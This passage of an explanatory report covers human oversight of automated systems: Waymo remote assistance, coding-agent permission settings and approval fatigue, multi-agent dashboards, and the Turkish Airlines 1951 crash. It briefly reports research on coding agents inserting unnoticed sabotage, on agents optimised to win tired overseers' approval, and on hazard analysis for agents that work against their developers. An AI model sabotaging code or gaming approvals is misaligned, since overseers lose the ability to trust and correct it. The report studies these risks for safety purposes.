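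Before Waymo published its account, Smith speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, that they might have rejected everything the assistants recommended, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Such a system can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff would. Waymo's admission of a backlog best fits the explanation of a poor system, but without a log of requests and response times, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the number of assistants and how much from the way Waymo organised their work.

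### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo's main change prevents the requests. Jain said at the hearing that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the invented example, this could keep requests below 20 a minute, so no backlog would form. Waymo also said it had created a triage system, trained its hotline staff further and arranged a line of communication that stays open during large events.

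The fleet-wide message raises the cars' level of automation during an outage, when the assistants are least able to help. It also removes a human check that Waymo had added for safety. It is hard to judge how much safety this loses, because assistants make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. The change applies only to dark signals, so another widespread event could still make many cars ask for help about something else.

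In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* reports that local officials can electronically order cars out of an emergency zone and that companies' data reports will cover immobilised vehicles. The 30-second limit addresses the 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't cover the cars' own requests for help, so a company could comply while its cars still waited half an hour for an assistant.

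A state law, SB 1246, goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028. Companies will need local technicians who can go to a stranded car, and will have to notify local governments of systemwide failures, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). They will also face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

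An earlier version of the bill limited how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor, but Legal 500's summary of the signed law mentions no such limit. A limit would have reduced assistants' ordinary workload, but it is not a reliable way to prepare for a blackout. In the example, halving the number of cars per assistant would be just enough to handle 40 requests a minute, but not 50. Cummings called instead for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman both want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

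### Fireworks and floods

No comparable blackout has yet tested the new instructions for dark signals, but other events have stopped many Waymo cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of them near the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. As in the blackout, a single outside event affected many cars, but faster answers from assistants could not have recharged their batteries or cleared the traffic.

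On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had been monitoring the forecast and had reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams before the pause (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before further storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

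Waymo responded much earlier to the storms than it had to the blackout, which looks like an improvement in management. But taking cars off the road avoids a surge of requests without showing that the assistants could handle one. It also works best when there is a forecast. After the blackout, Koopman worried about an earthquake, which would give Waymo no time to shrink its fleet and could knock out traffic lights, block roads and cut the wireless network at the same time.

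## Office workers and programmers running several AI agents

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from cars that someone else sent out. A programmer who runs several coding agents also answers their questions, but she assigned the work herself and is responsible for the result.

Suppose a programmer is running three agents. The checkout agent is repairing an online shop's payment page and asks for approval before every file change and command. The design agent edits files freely but asks before it runs a command. The upgrade agent is modernising old code and never asks for approval. If she goes to lunch for an hour, the checkout agent stops almost at once. The design agent rewrites a dozen files and stops when it has to run a test. The upgrade agent keeps going for the whole hour, even if it misread its instructions in the first minute.

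All three agents may be copies of the same product, so their windows look alike. The drone experiments linked mixed levels of automation to mode errors, and this programmer has few visual cues to help her avoid them. After a morning with the checkout agent, she might tell the upgrade agent to tidy a folder, mistakenly expecting it to ask for approval before deleting anything.

### Permission settings as levels of automation

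Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers settings like these. It originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. That was safe, but users couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could write rules that exempted some actions, or turn off all approval requests.

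In 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would use auto mode from 14 August unless the user had chosen another setting. The settings correspond roughly to these levels on the ten-point scale:

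| Setting | What the agent does | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Waits for approval before each file change or command | 5 |
| User's own rules | Carries out the listed kinds of action and requests approval for the rest | 7 for listed actions, 5 for others |
| Auto mode | Acts if the classifier allows it; otherwise finds another way or asks the user | 7, sometimes 5 |
| No checks | Acts without approval or an automated check | 7 or higher |

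The scale hardly distinguishes the last two settings, because it describes only the interaction between the system and its operator. It omits any second machine that checks the first.

Auto mode is also a form of adaptive automation. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. This is a sensible precaution for one agent, but someone running several may not notice the change. She could come back to an agent she thought was working and find it had been waiting for approval since shortly after she left.

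### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule exempting some commands from these requests, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks switched off.

A perfectly attentive programmer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless and useful, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

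The classifier blocked 800 commands that the human testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated. People protecting their own database might check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product and has an interest in agents that run longer without interruption. Still, these factors don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

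Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue". Some of the drop may have another cause, since the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. If the number of requests does wear people down, running several agents would wear them down sooner. An operator whose agents each send ten requests an hour would reach her fiftieth request after five hours with one agent and after one hour with five.

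When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users who reject a plan may only have had a different idea, but the rejection shows that they read it.

### How developers keep track of parallel agents

In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft Research who regularly supervised several coding agents at once (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). On average, the interviewees estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several AI sessions in parallel, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Eight of the 14 typically had three sessions open. One described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud, but otherwise the most anyone had run at once was eight.

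Most had started a second agent to fill the time they spent waiting for the first, and that waiting time then disappeared. One developer who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

Interviewees missed requests because they were looking at another window. They relied on glances and on small signs, such as a moving icon that stopped, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting a while for an answer. Questions and errors needed the fastest response but were also the signals people missed most often. In the MIT drone experiment, too, most of the waiting occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed her.

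They also lost track of what each agent was doing. By the time one developer got back to the first window, they couldn't remember or find what they had told the agent there. Rereading the session adds to the interaction time used to calculate fan-out.

The interviewees had worked out their own remedies. They divided the work in advance, kept the agents out of each other's files, had decisions written down in text files, and arranged their windows to see every session. Long and colleagues grouped these habits into five practices and built a tool to support them. The practices are planning, isolating, logging, observing, and triaging (deciding which agent needs attention first).

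### A dashboard for parallel agents

The tool, ParallelPilot, runs alongside a developer's usual programs. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other and proposes how to divide them among agents. A logger records each session and summarises it at several lengths. A dashboard shows what every agent is doing, and an agent's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer.

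Sixteen people from the company tested ParallelPilot in August 2026. Nearly all rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small apps for up to 20 minutes, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The experimenters balanced the order and the pairing of app and tool. Each app came with six tickets (written requests for changes). Two tickets affected the same file, two depended on each other, and one required a product decision.

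| Average | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 | Yes |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
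| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trust in the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

Participants completed tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot, while the largest number of agents they used at once rose by only 41%, so the extra agents probably don't account for the whole gain. Agents may also have spent less time waiting for answers, or participants may have put the tickets in a better order. The planning screen also used a language model to divide the tickets and write each agent's opening instructions, which participants otherwise did themselves or had to ask Copilot to do. Long and colleagues tested the tool as a whole, so they can't say which part helped.

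The workload result covers only the effort of tracking agents and switching between them, which participants rated on single questions rather than a full scale such as the NASA-TLX. Someone who spends less effort on each agent but runs more of them may end the day just as tired.

The larger gap concerns code quality. The experimenters checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change in the code, but they neither required participants to review the code nor measured whether participants would have caught a mistake in it. The 63% therefore measures how fast participants got tickets implemented, not how fast they produced code that a company could safely use. Long and colleagues cite a separate study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

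The ratings of control fit this concern. Participants were much better at noticing that an agent needed them, but not clearly better at knowing what to do. With 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, when Long and colleagues asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

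Some participants explained that checking each window by hand had been tedious but had also reminded them what each agent was doing. With the dashboard, one focused "less on what each agent is doing but overall progress", and another admitted to "not thinking as hard". Similarly, ratings of awareness of overall progress rose from 3.44 to 6.06, while ratings of awareness of each agent's work rose only from 4.00 to 5.06, an increase that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of comparisons. The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell also had difficulty keeping track of what individual robots were doing.

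### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of a much wider group of workers, conducted by a team from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside. It covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, according to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*.

Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that the survey defined this as mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond a person's cognitive capacity. Workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), those whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and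 19% more information overload.

Workers rated their own productivity highest when using three AI tools. Rogelberg writes that these ratings plummeted at four or more, whereas The Decoder reports the drop "beyond four" and calls three tools the limit.

The survey can't establish such a limit. Nobody assigned the workers a number of tools, and they answered the survey only once. People who use five tools may have more demanding jobs, or may have tried five because none of them worked well. Either would produce lower ratings even if the number of tools did no harm. The ratings are also self-reported, and people can feel productive without producing more.

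The number of tools a person uses also doesn't show how many agents they supervise. A programmer can run eight agents in one tool, while a marketing manager can use four tools one after another without ever supervising two things at once. The MIT drone and ParallelPilot experiments also suggest that capacity depends on the display and the task. After a few minutes' training with a new display, ParallelPilot participants ran about one more agent at their peak, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed human limit.

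The 14% includes everyone who said they had *ever* felt this way, so a single bad afternoon counts as much as daily exhaustion. The question's wording also attributed the fatigue to excessive use of AI, so workers could not report fatigue without agreeing that AI had caused it.

BCG advises companies on how to organise their work, and Julie Bedard, one of the survey's authors, recommends redesigning jobs and training employees. The findings may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication. Rogelberg reports that an eight-month study of a 200-person technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly found that AI tools increased employees' workload and led to more burnout. The survey is best read as a sign that overseeing AI tires some people.

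### When an agent should interrupt

Fewer questions would tire the operator less, but an agent that doesn't ask may wait, waste time or do the wrong thing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled this trade-off mathematically for several agents that share one operator.

In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send a question to the operator, who is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time. Each task has a weight *w*, the penalty for delaying it by one period. Searches, questions and answers also carry penalties.

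Wang and colleagues show two agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that need the same person at the same time. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Suppose only the operator knows the answers, neither agent has other work, and the operator is available half the time, so each answer takes two periods on average. The checkout has a weight of 4 and the report a weight of 1.

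| Answered first | Average wait for the checkout | Average wait for the report | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 2 periods | 4 periods | 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12 |
| Report | 4 periods | 2 periods | 4 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 18 |

The operator should answer the checkout agent first. If each agent had its own operator, the cost would be 10, so sharing one operator adds 2 even in the better order. Wang and colleagues call this extra cost the price of shared attention. In this simple case, it equals the smaller weight times the average wait for an answer, 1/*a*.

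If the answer may be in the records, the agent might find it without help. Suppose an agent has no other work, has already sent its question, and finds that the operator is away. It should keep searching as long as

*q* × (*h* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, *h* is the cost of the operator's time to answer, and *c* is the cost of a search. A successful search saves both the operator's time and the expected wait. In one of the paper's examples, *h* and *w* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, and the first search has a 30% chance of success. It is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, far more than it costs. But each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. After five failures, another search is worth only about 0.07, and the agent should stop and wait.

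An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner than one without, because it can carry on with that work while the question waits, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from it. Letting agents withdraw questions that they have since answered themselves can also help. In another example, this option makes it best to ask at once. The chance that the operator has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, but the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55. By the paper's formula, this saving disappears if the operator's time to answer is worth 20% more than the example assumes.

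The best order can also change when another agent joins the queue. Suppose task A has a weight of 4 and a 75% chance that its answer is in the records, while task B has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance. With only these two, the operator should answer A first because it is more urgent. If task C joins them, with a weight of 0.5 and no chance that its answer is in the records, the operator should instead answer B first while A's agent searches. That agent will probably find the answer, leaving the operator free to answer C in the next period. Scoring each task separately therefore cannot give the right order in both cases.

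Wang and colleagues therefore propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% lower than when agents always asked about the most important task first, and 29% lower than when each agent searched once before asking. But the cost of a simpler policy that ignored the competition between agents was only about 1% higher, so a person with three agents may not need the more complex policy. Its advantage over the simpler one grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

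The model assumes that the operator always answers correctly and needs no time to switch between tasks. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they handled more requests. If answers to agents' questions also get worse, each question has a downside that the model leaves out, and agents should ask less often than the model implies. Switching time is a reason to group questions from the same task, even if this delays a few of them. The model also needs a central program that receives every agent's questions, which someone using agents from three companies is unlikely to have.

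### Do agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build agents makes oversight worse the longer it lasts. Agents need supervision while they run because nobody can list all their failures in advance. But the supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the job done. Plans, commands and explanations appear faster than she can read them, so she starts to approve by habit. Meanwhile her own skills fade, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

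They add that training could make the problem worse. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success, it may train its agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agents would then get better at winning approval but not at the work itself.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment and the comments of the ParallelPilot participants support the claim about habit. The evidence for the loss of skill comes largely from self-reports and from studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, and an hour-long session with a dashboard can't show whether a programmer's skills will have declined in two years. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential mechanism.

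One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that no display can fix a shift that is too long or a bonus that rewards speed.

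Their remedies include having an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, letting software check whatever doesn't need judgement, and limiting what an agent may do without approval. They also suggest breaks, regular practice without AI, and planting errors to test whether the overseer is still paying attention. Anthropic used dangerous commands for this kind of test, and most people failed it.

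These remedies would deliberately remove the operator from some decisions. Judging by Anthropic's figures, that is reasonable for single commands, because people catch so little when reviewing them. An automated first review could leave her more attention for whole plans, which people do question. It wouldn't replace her judgement, because a classifier is meant to detect dangerous actions, not wrong ones. If the checkout agent wrongly guesses that customers may combine two discounts, none of its commands will look dangerous, and the shop may lose money until someone reads the code.

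The ParallelPilot ratings support triage, since participants noticed agents' needs much more reliably. Summaries are riskier. They save reading time, but they can be wrong or hide a failure, and an operator who reads only summaries can't tell. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking them against the raw record of the agent's actions. Long and colleagues want operators to be able to get quickly from the summary to the code, with more detail for risky changes than for trivial ones.

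### Agents that edit the same files

Better approvals and displays help with each agent's work, but parallel agents can also interfere with each other. Of the 16 people who tested ParallelPilot, 14 had previously experienced overlapping or conflicting edits. One interviewed developer found that reconciling such edits took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Developers often give each agent its own copy of the code. This stops agents from overwriting each other's work, but conflicts may not appear until someone combines the copies. Suppose the design agent renames a function while the checkout agent writes new code that uses the old name. Each copy passes its tests, and neither agent has made a mistake, but the combined program fails.

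ParallelPilot's planning screen is meant to prevent this by flagging tasks that change the same file or depend on each other's results. Participants reported less overlap with the screen than without it (2.13 versus 3.06 on the seven-point scale), but the difference fell just short of significance after correction. Participants didn't have to merge the agents' changes in either condition, so the 63% gain doesn't account for the time a developer would spend finding and fixing such conflicts.

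## Turkish Airlines flight 1951: an autopilot and an autothrottle working against each other

Just as parallel coding agents can interfere with each other through a shared file, aircraft systems can interfere through a shared quantity such as airspeed, which depends on both the engines and the angle of the nose. This happened on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul that crashed 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the flight from its data and voice recorders.

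### Two controllers and two altimeters

On an approach, the autopilot keeps the aircraft on the glide path, a radio beam that slopes down to the runway at about three degrees. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold the speed the pilots have selected. If the aircraft slows, its wings produce less lift, so the autopilot raises the nose to stay on the glide path. This adds drag and slows the aircraft further unless the autothrottle adds thrust.

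The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, so the right autopilot was on, and it took its height from the right altimeter. But the autothrottle uses the left altimeter no matter who is flying, and switches to the right one only if the left signals a failure. The Board calls this a relic of the original 737 design, which gave priority to the captain's side.

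The left altimeter gave wrong readings from shortly after take-off, and on the approach it showed −8 feet. The altimeter didn't mark this value as invalid, so the autothrottle continued to use it.

Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which cuts the thrust to idle. It does so when four conditions are met: the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one. The false reading met the height condition early, but the other conditions were not all met until the pilots had extended the flaps and begun their final descent.

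### The last two minutes

| Time | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | The aircraft lines up with the runway, above the glide path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | The pilots select a descent, and the autothrottle cuts the thrust to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 knots | The pilots set the flaps for landing |
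| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | The speed falls below the selected landing speed |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 knots | The stall warning shakes the control columns |

At first, the descent was steep enough to maintain speed with the engines idling. On the shallower glide path, the aircraft slowed at idle thrust, and the autopilot raised the nose further and further. In the 24 seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft lost 37 knots, about 1.5 knots per second.

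Within a second of the warning, someone, probably the first officer, pushed the control column forward, and the thrust levers moved about halfway. The captain then took over, and the first officer apparently let go. The autothrottle was still in retard flare mode, so it pulled the levers back to idle. Pushing the levers without disconnecting the autothrottle was a mode error, because pilots can adjust them by hand in the usual approach mode.

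One of the pilots then disconnected the autothrottle, but the levers stayed at idle for another seven seconds. The pilots selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled: its wings had lost much of their lift. Boeing's tests indicate that recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude, but the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet. Simulator tests indicated that immediate full thrust would have saved it.

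### Emergent behaviour or a sensor fault passed on?

The autopilot and the autothrottle each followed their own rules. At a height reading of −8 feet, the autothrottle's rules required idle thrust. The autopilot's rules required it to hold the glide path, which it could do only by raising the nose. In an ordinary landing, idle thrust and a rising nose are deliberately combined for a few seconds just above the runway. On flight 1951, the combination began at 1,300 feet and lasted about a minute.

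This can reasonably be called a sensor fault that one system passed to another. With a correct height reading, the autothrottle would not have entered retard flare, and idle thrust was wrong for an aircraft on the glide path whatever the autopilot did. In the night-shift example, repairing one component would likewise have ended the trouble with the wrongly blocked payroll provider.

Thales, which made the altimeter's computer, objected to the word "erroneous". The computer's valid range is −20 to 2,500 feet, and it worked properly in tests after the crash. Thales suspected that the signal had passed directly from the transmitting antenna to the receiving antenna, perhaps because of ice or corrosion. The Board found no single cause. Thales had an interest in clearing its product, but even if the company was right, the altimeter system still supplied a false height.

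The stall can be seen as emergent behaviour because a false height alone doesn't make an aircraft stall. This aircraft recorded 148 false heights over 1,143 flights in the ten months before the crash. If the engines idle and nothing holds the aircraft on the glide path, it tends to lower its nose and descend faster, which preserves its speed. If the pilots control the thrust, they can add more when needed. The steady loss of speed on a correct path required both the autopilot and the autothrottle. The autopilot also hid the problem by keeping the aircraft on the glide path as its speed fell.

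The crash is best described as a sensor fault that led to emergent behaviour. Naming both the fault and the behaviour is useful because they suggest different repairs. A better altimeter would remove this trigger, while a rule against holding idle thrust when the speed is too low would also protect against unforeseen triggers.

Boeing had already tried to fix the connection between the systems. From 2006, new 737s came with software that compared the two altimeters and allowed retard flare only if they agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it. Tests after the crash showed that the software did not always prevent an unwanted retard flare.

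### Why three pilots noticed late

The pilots knew something was wrong with an altimeter. A landing gear warning had sounded when they were above 8,000 feet, and the captain had said "radio altimeter". The second autopilot would not engage. On the final approach, guidance bars disappeared from the captain's display, and an amber light warned against arming the speed brakes while a green one indicated they were armed. A third pilot, on board as a safety pilot because the first officer was still in training, mentioned the altimeter failure about 70 seconds before the stall warning.

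None of these clues suggested a problem with the thrust. According to the pilots' documentation, the right altimeter supplied the height when the right autopilot was on, and no manual or course mentioned that the autothrottle used the left one. The pilots therefore had some of the facts but could not work out what they meant for the approach. Watching the displays more closely would not have closed this gap in situation awareness.

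The only direct sign of the new mode was the word "RETARD" at the top of both pilots' displays. That word also appears during some ordinary descents. The Board cites research showing that pilots don't actively look at these mode labels. Turkish Airlines required pilots to call out mode changes, but some only checked them silently, and the voice recorder picked up no such calls on this flight.

The approach made idle thrust look normal. Air traffic control had directed the aircraft to line up with the runway from 5.5 nautical miles away. At 2,000 feet, it needed at least 6.2 miles to meet the glide path from below. It was therefore about 170 feet too high and had to lose both height and speed, as an aircraft does with its engines at idle. For roughly 75 of the 100 seconds between the start of the descent and the stall warning, the speed looked normal. After that, the pilots would have had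 to notice that the thrust had not gone up again.

By then the crew were busy because the late line-up had created extra work. They were still going through the landing checklist below 800 feet, although the airline required them to finish it by 1,000 feet. Someone moved the speed brake lever in and out of position three times. The captain was also teaching the first officer, and he asked the safety pilot to alert the cabin crew. When the captain called out "500 feet", the speed on the same display was about 19 knots too low. The Board notes that reading a number on a moving tape takes more attention than glancing at the needle on an older round dial.

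Three pilots should provide more protection than two only if at least one of them is free to monitor the flight, but on flight 1951 the late approach occupied all three.

### What the Board blamed

The Board concluded that the captain should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet, as the airline's rules required when the approach was not yet stable. It also found that the crew failed to monitor speed and carried out the stall recovery incorrectly. However, the captain had last trained for this recovery about thirteen years earlier, and the European rules his airline followed didn't require him to practise it again.

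Its criticism of Boeing concerned what the company had known. In 2004, Boeing's safety reviewers discussed two flights on which a negative height reading had triggered retard flare, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. They decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. That year, Boeing advised airlines not to use the associated autothrottle for landing if an altimeter was out of order before the flight, but it gave no equivalent advice about an altimeter that failed in the air.

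Boeing replied that a checklist needs a failure that pilots can readily identify, and this failure set off no alert. This is a fair objection to a checklist, but it undermines the claim that pilots had enough warning. The Board thought Boeing should have informed pilots another way, such as in a bulletin.

Boeing knew of only 12 cases of unwanted retard flare between 1999 and mid-2009, in a fleet that flew millions of hours a year. The Board questioned whether total flying time was the right basis for calculating the risk, because the problem can arise only during an approach. If the approach takes five minutes of a three-hour flight, the rate per hour of approach is 36 times the rate per hour of flight. Pilots also rarely reported the false heights. Turkish Airlines' safety department received 550 reports from flight crews in 2008, and none mentioned radio altimeters. Retard flare had activated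 on two other recorded flights of the same aircraft, and the crews had not reported it.

Critics have faulted the Board as both too easy and too hard on Boeing. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times report that expert studies unavailable to the public had found "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments" at Boeing. James Albright's *case study turkish airlines 1951* complains that the investigators blamed Boeing and treated the crew almost as bystanders.

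The published report criticises both Boeing and the crew, so the dispute is about emphasis. The crew could have prevented the crash without understanding the autothrottle, by abandoning the approach or watching the speed. But Boeing's decision in 2004 relied on pilots to catch a rare fault in a system that nearly always worked, and people are poor at monitoring such systems. The crew's lapse was therefore a foreseeable weakness of the design, and the argument for emphasising Boeing's responsibility is stronger.

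### Looking for dangerous commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, is a method for finding such couplings before an accident. The analyst looks for dangerous commands, whether or not any part has broken. She first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too slowly near the ground. She then draws a diagram of which controller commands what, and what information each receives. For every command, she asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

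| When is it dangerous to… | Autothrottle: cut thrust to idle | Autopilot: raise the nose |
|---|---|---|
| omit the command? | At touchdown, when the aircraft needs to slow down | When the aircraft is sinking below the glide path |
| give it? | When the aircraft needs thrust to hold its speed | When speed is low and thrust is idle |
| give it at the wrong time? | Well before the runway | After the aircraft has already sunk too far |
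| continue it too long? | After speed falls below the selected value | Until the wings stall |

The analyst then asks how each dangerous command could arise. The autothrottle might cut the thrust too early because it receives a false height reading. The autopilot might keep raising the nose because its rules leave speed control to the autothrottle. The diagram shows that both controllers affect airspeed, so the analyst also has to ask what happens if the autothrottle stops controlling it.

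The answers become requirements. For example, the autothrottle must not hold idle thrust in the air while the speed is below the selected value, and the autopilot must alert the pilots before the nose gets too high. These requirements would help even if both altimeters were wrong in the same way, which comparing them could not detect. This table is much easier to fill in after the crash than before it.

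### Asking who needs to observe, predict and direct whom

Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed interdependence analysis, which starts from teamwork instead of hazards. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) compare interdependence to playing a piece of music as a duet, where the notes are the same as in a solo but the players also have to coordinate.

Some interdependent relationships are required, such as the autothrottle's dependence on an altimeter for height. Others are opportunistic: they may improve the work, but it can continue without them. A warning from the safety pilot about the falling speed would have been opportunistic, so an analysis that includes only required relationships would miss it.

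The analyst breaks the work into tasks and notes who can do each one and who could help. For each pair, she asks what one needs to observe and predict about the other, and how it can direct the other. On flight 1951, the pilots could observe the word "RETARD" and the idle thrust levers, but not which altimeter the autothrottle was using. They could not predict that the levers would slide back. They could direct the autothrottle by disconnecting it, but only if they realised they had to.

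The same questions apply between machines. We can ask whether the autopilot receives the autothrottle's mode, can predict that the thrust will stay at idle, can request more thrust, and can alert the pilots that it is running out of ways to hold the path. In STPA, the problem would be a command to forbid, while in interdependence analysis it would be information or influence that one party lacks. Interdependence analysis leads more directly to changes in displays and training, but it can also give false comfort, because a designer could tick "observable" for a label that pilots rarely look at.

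### Do these methods find more, and do they work for AI agents?

Leveson and John Thomas write in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that, in comparisons on real systems, STPA found everything the older methods found plus many more scenarios, often involving software and no component failure. They promote the method, so independent tests are more informative. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system and compared it with failure mode and effects analysis, which works through the ways each part can fail. Both methods found nearly all the types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and the older method found more component failures. This one case is better evidence for using the two methods together than for replacing one with the other.

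The evidence that interdependence analysis finds hazards other methods miss is weaker. Johnson's team used the method to design its winning entry for the virtual round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2013. The win suggests only that the method can help people and robots work together.

Boeing knew by 2004 that a false height could trigger retard flare during an approach, so finding the hazard was not the main obstacle in its case either. STPA might have made the consequences clearer, but it would have prevented the crash only if it had also changed Boeing's judgement that pilots would notice in time.

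Researchers have started to apply STPA to AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) used it on a published safety argument for controlling an AI agent that might work against its developer. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He tested the method only on paper, so his analysis doesn't show that it would reduce accidents with deployed agents.

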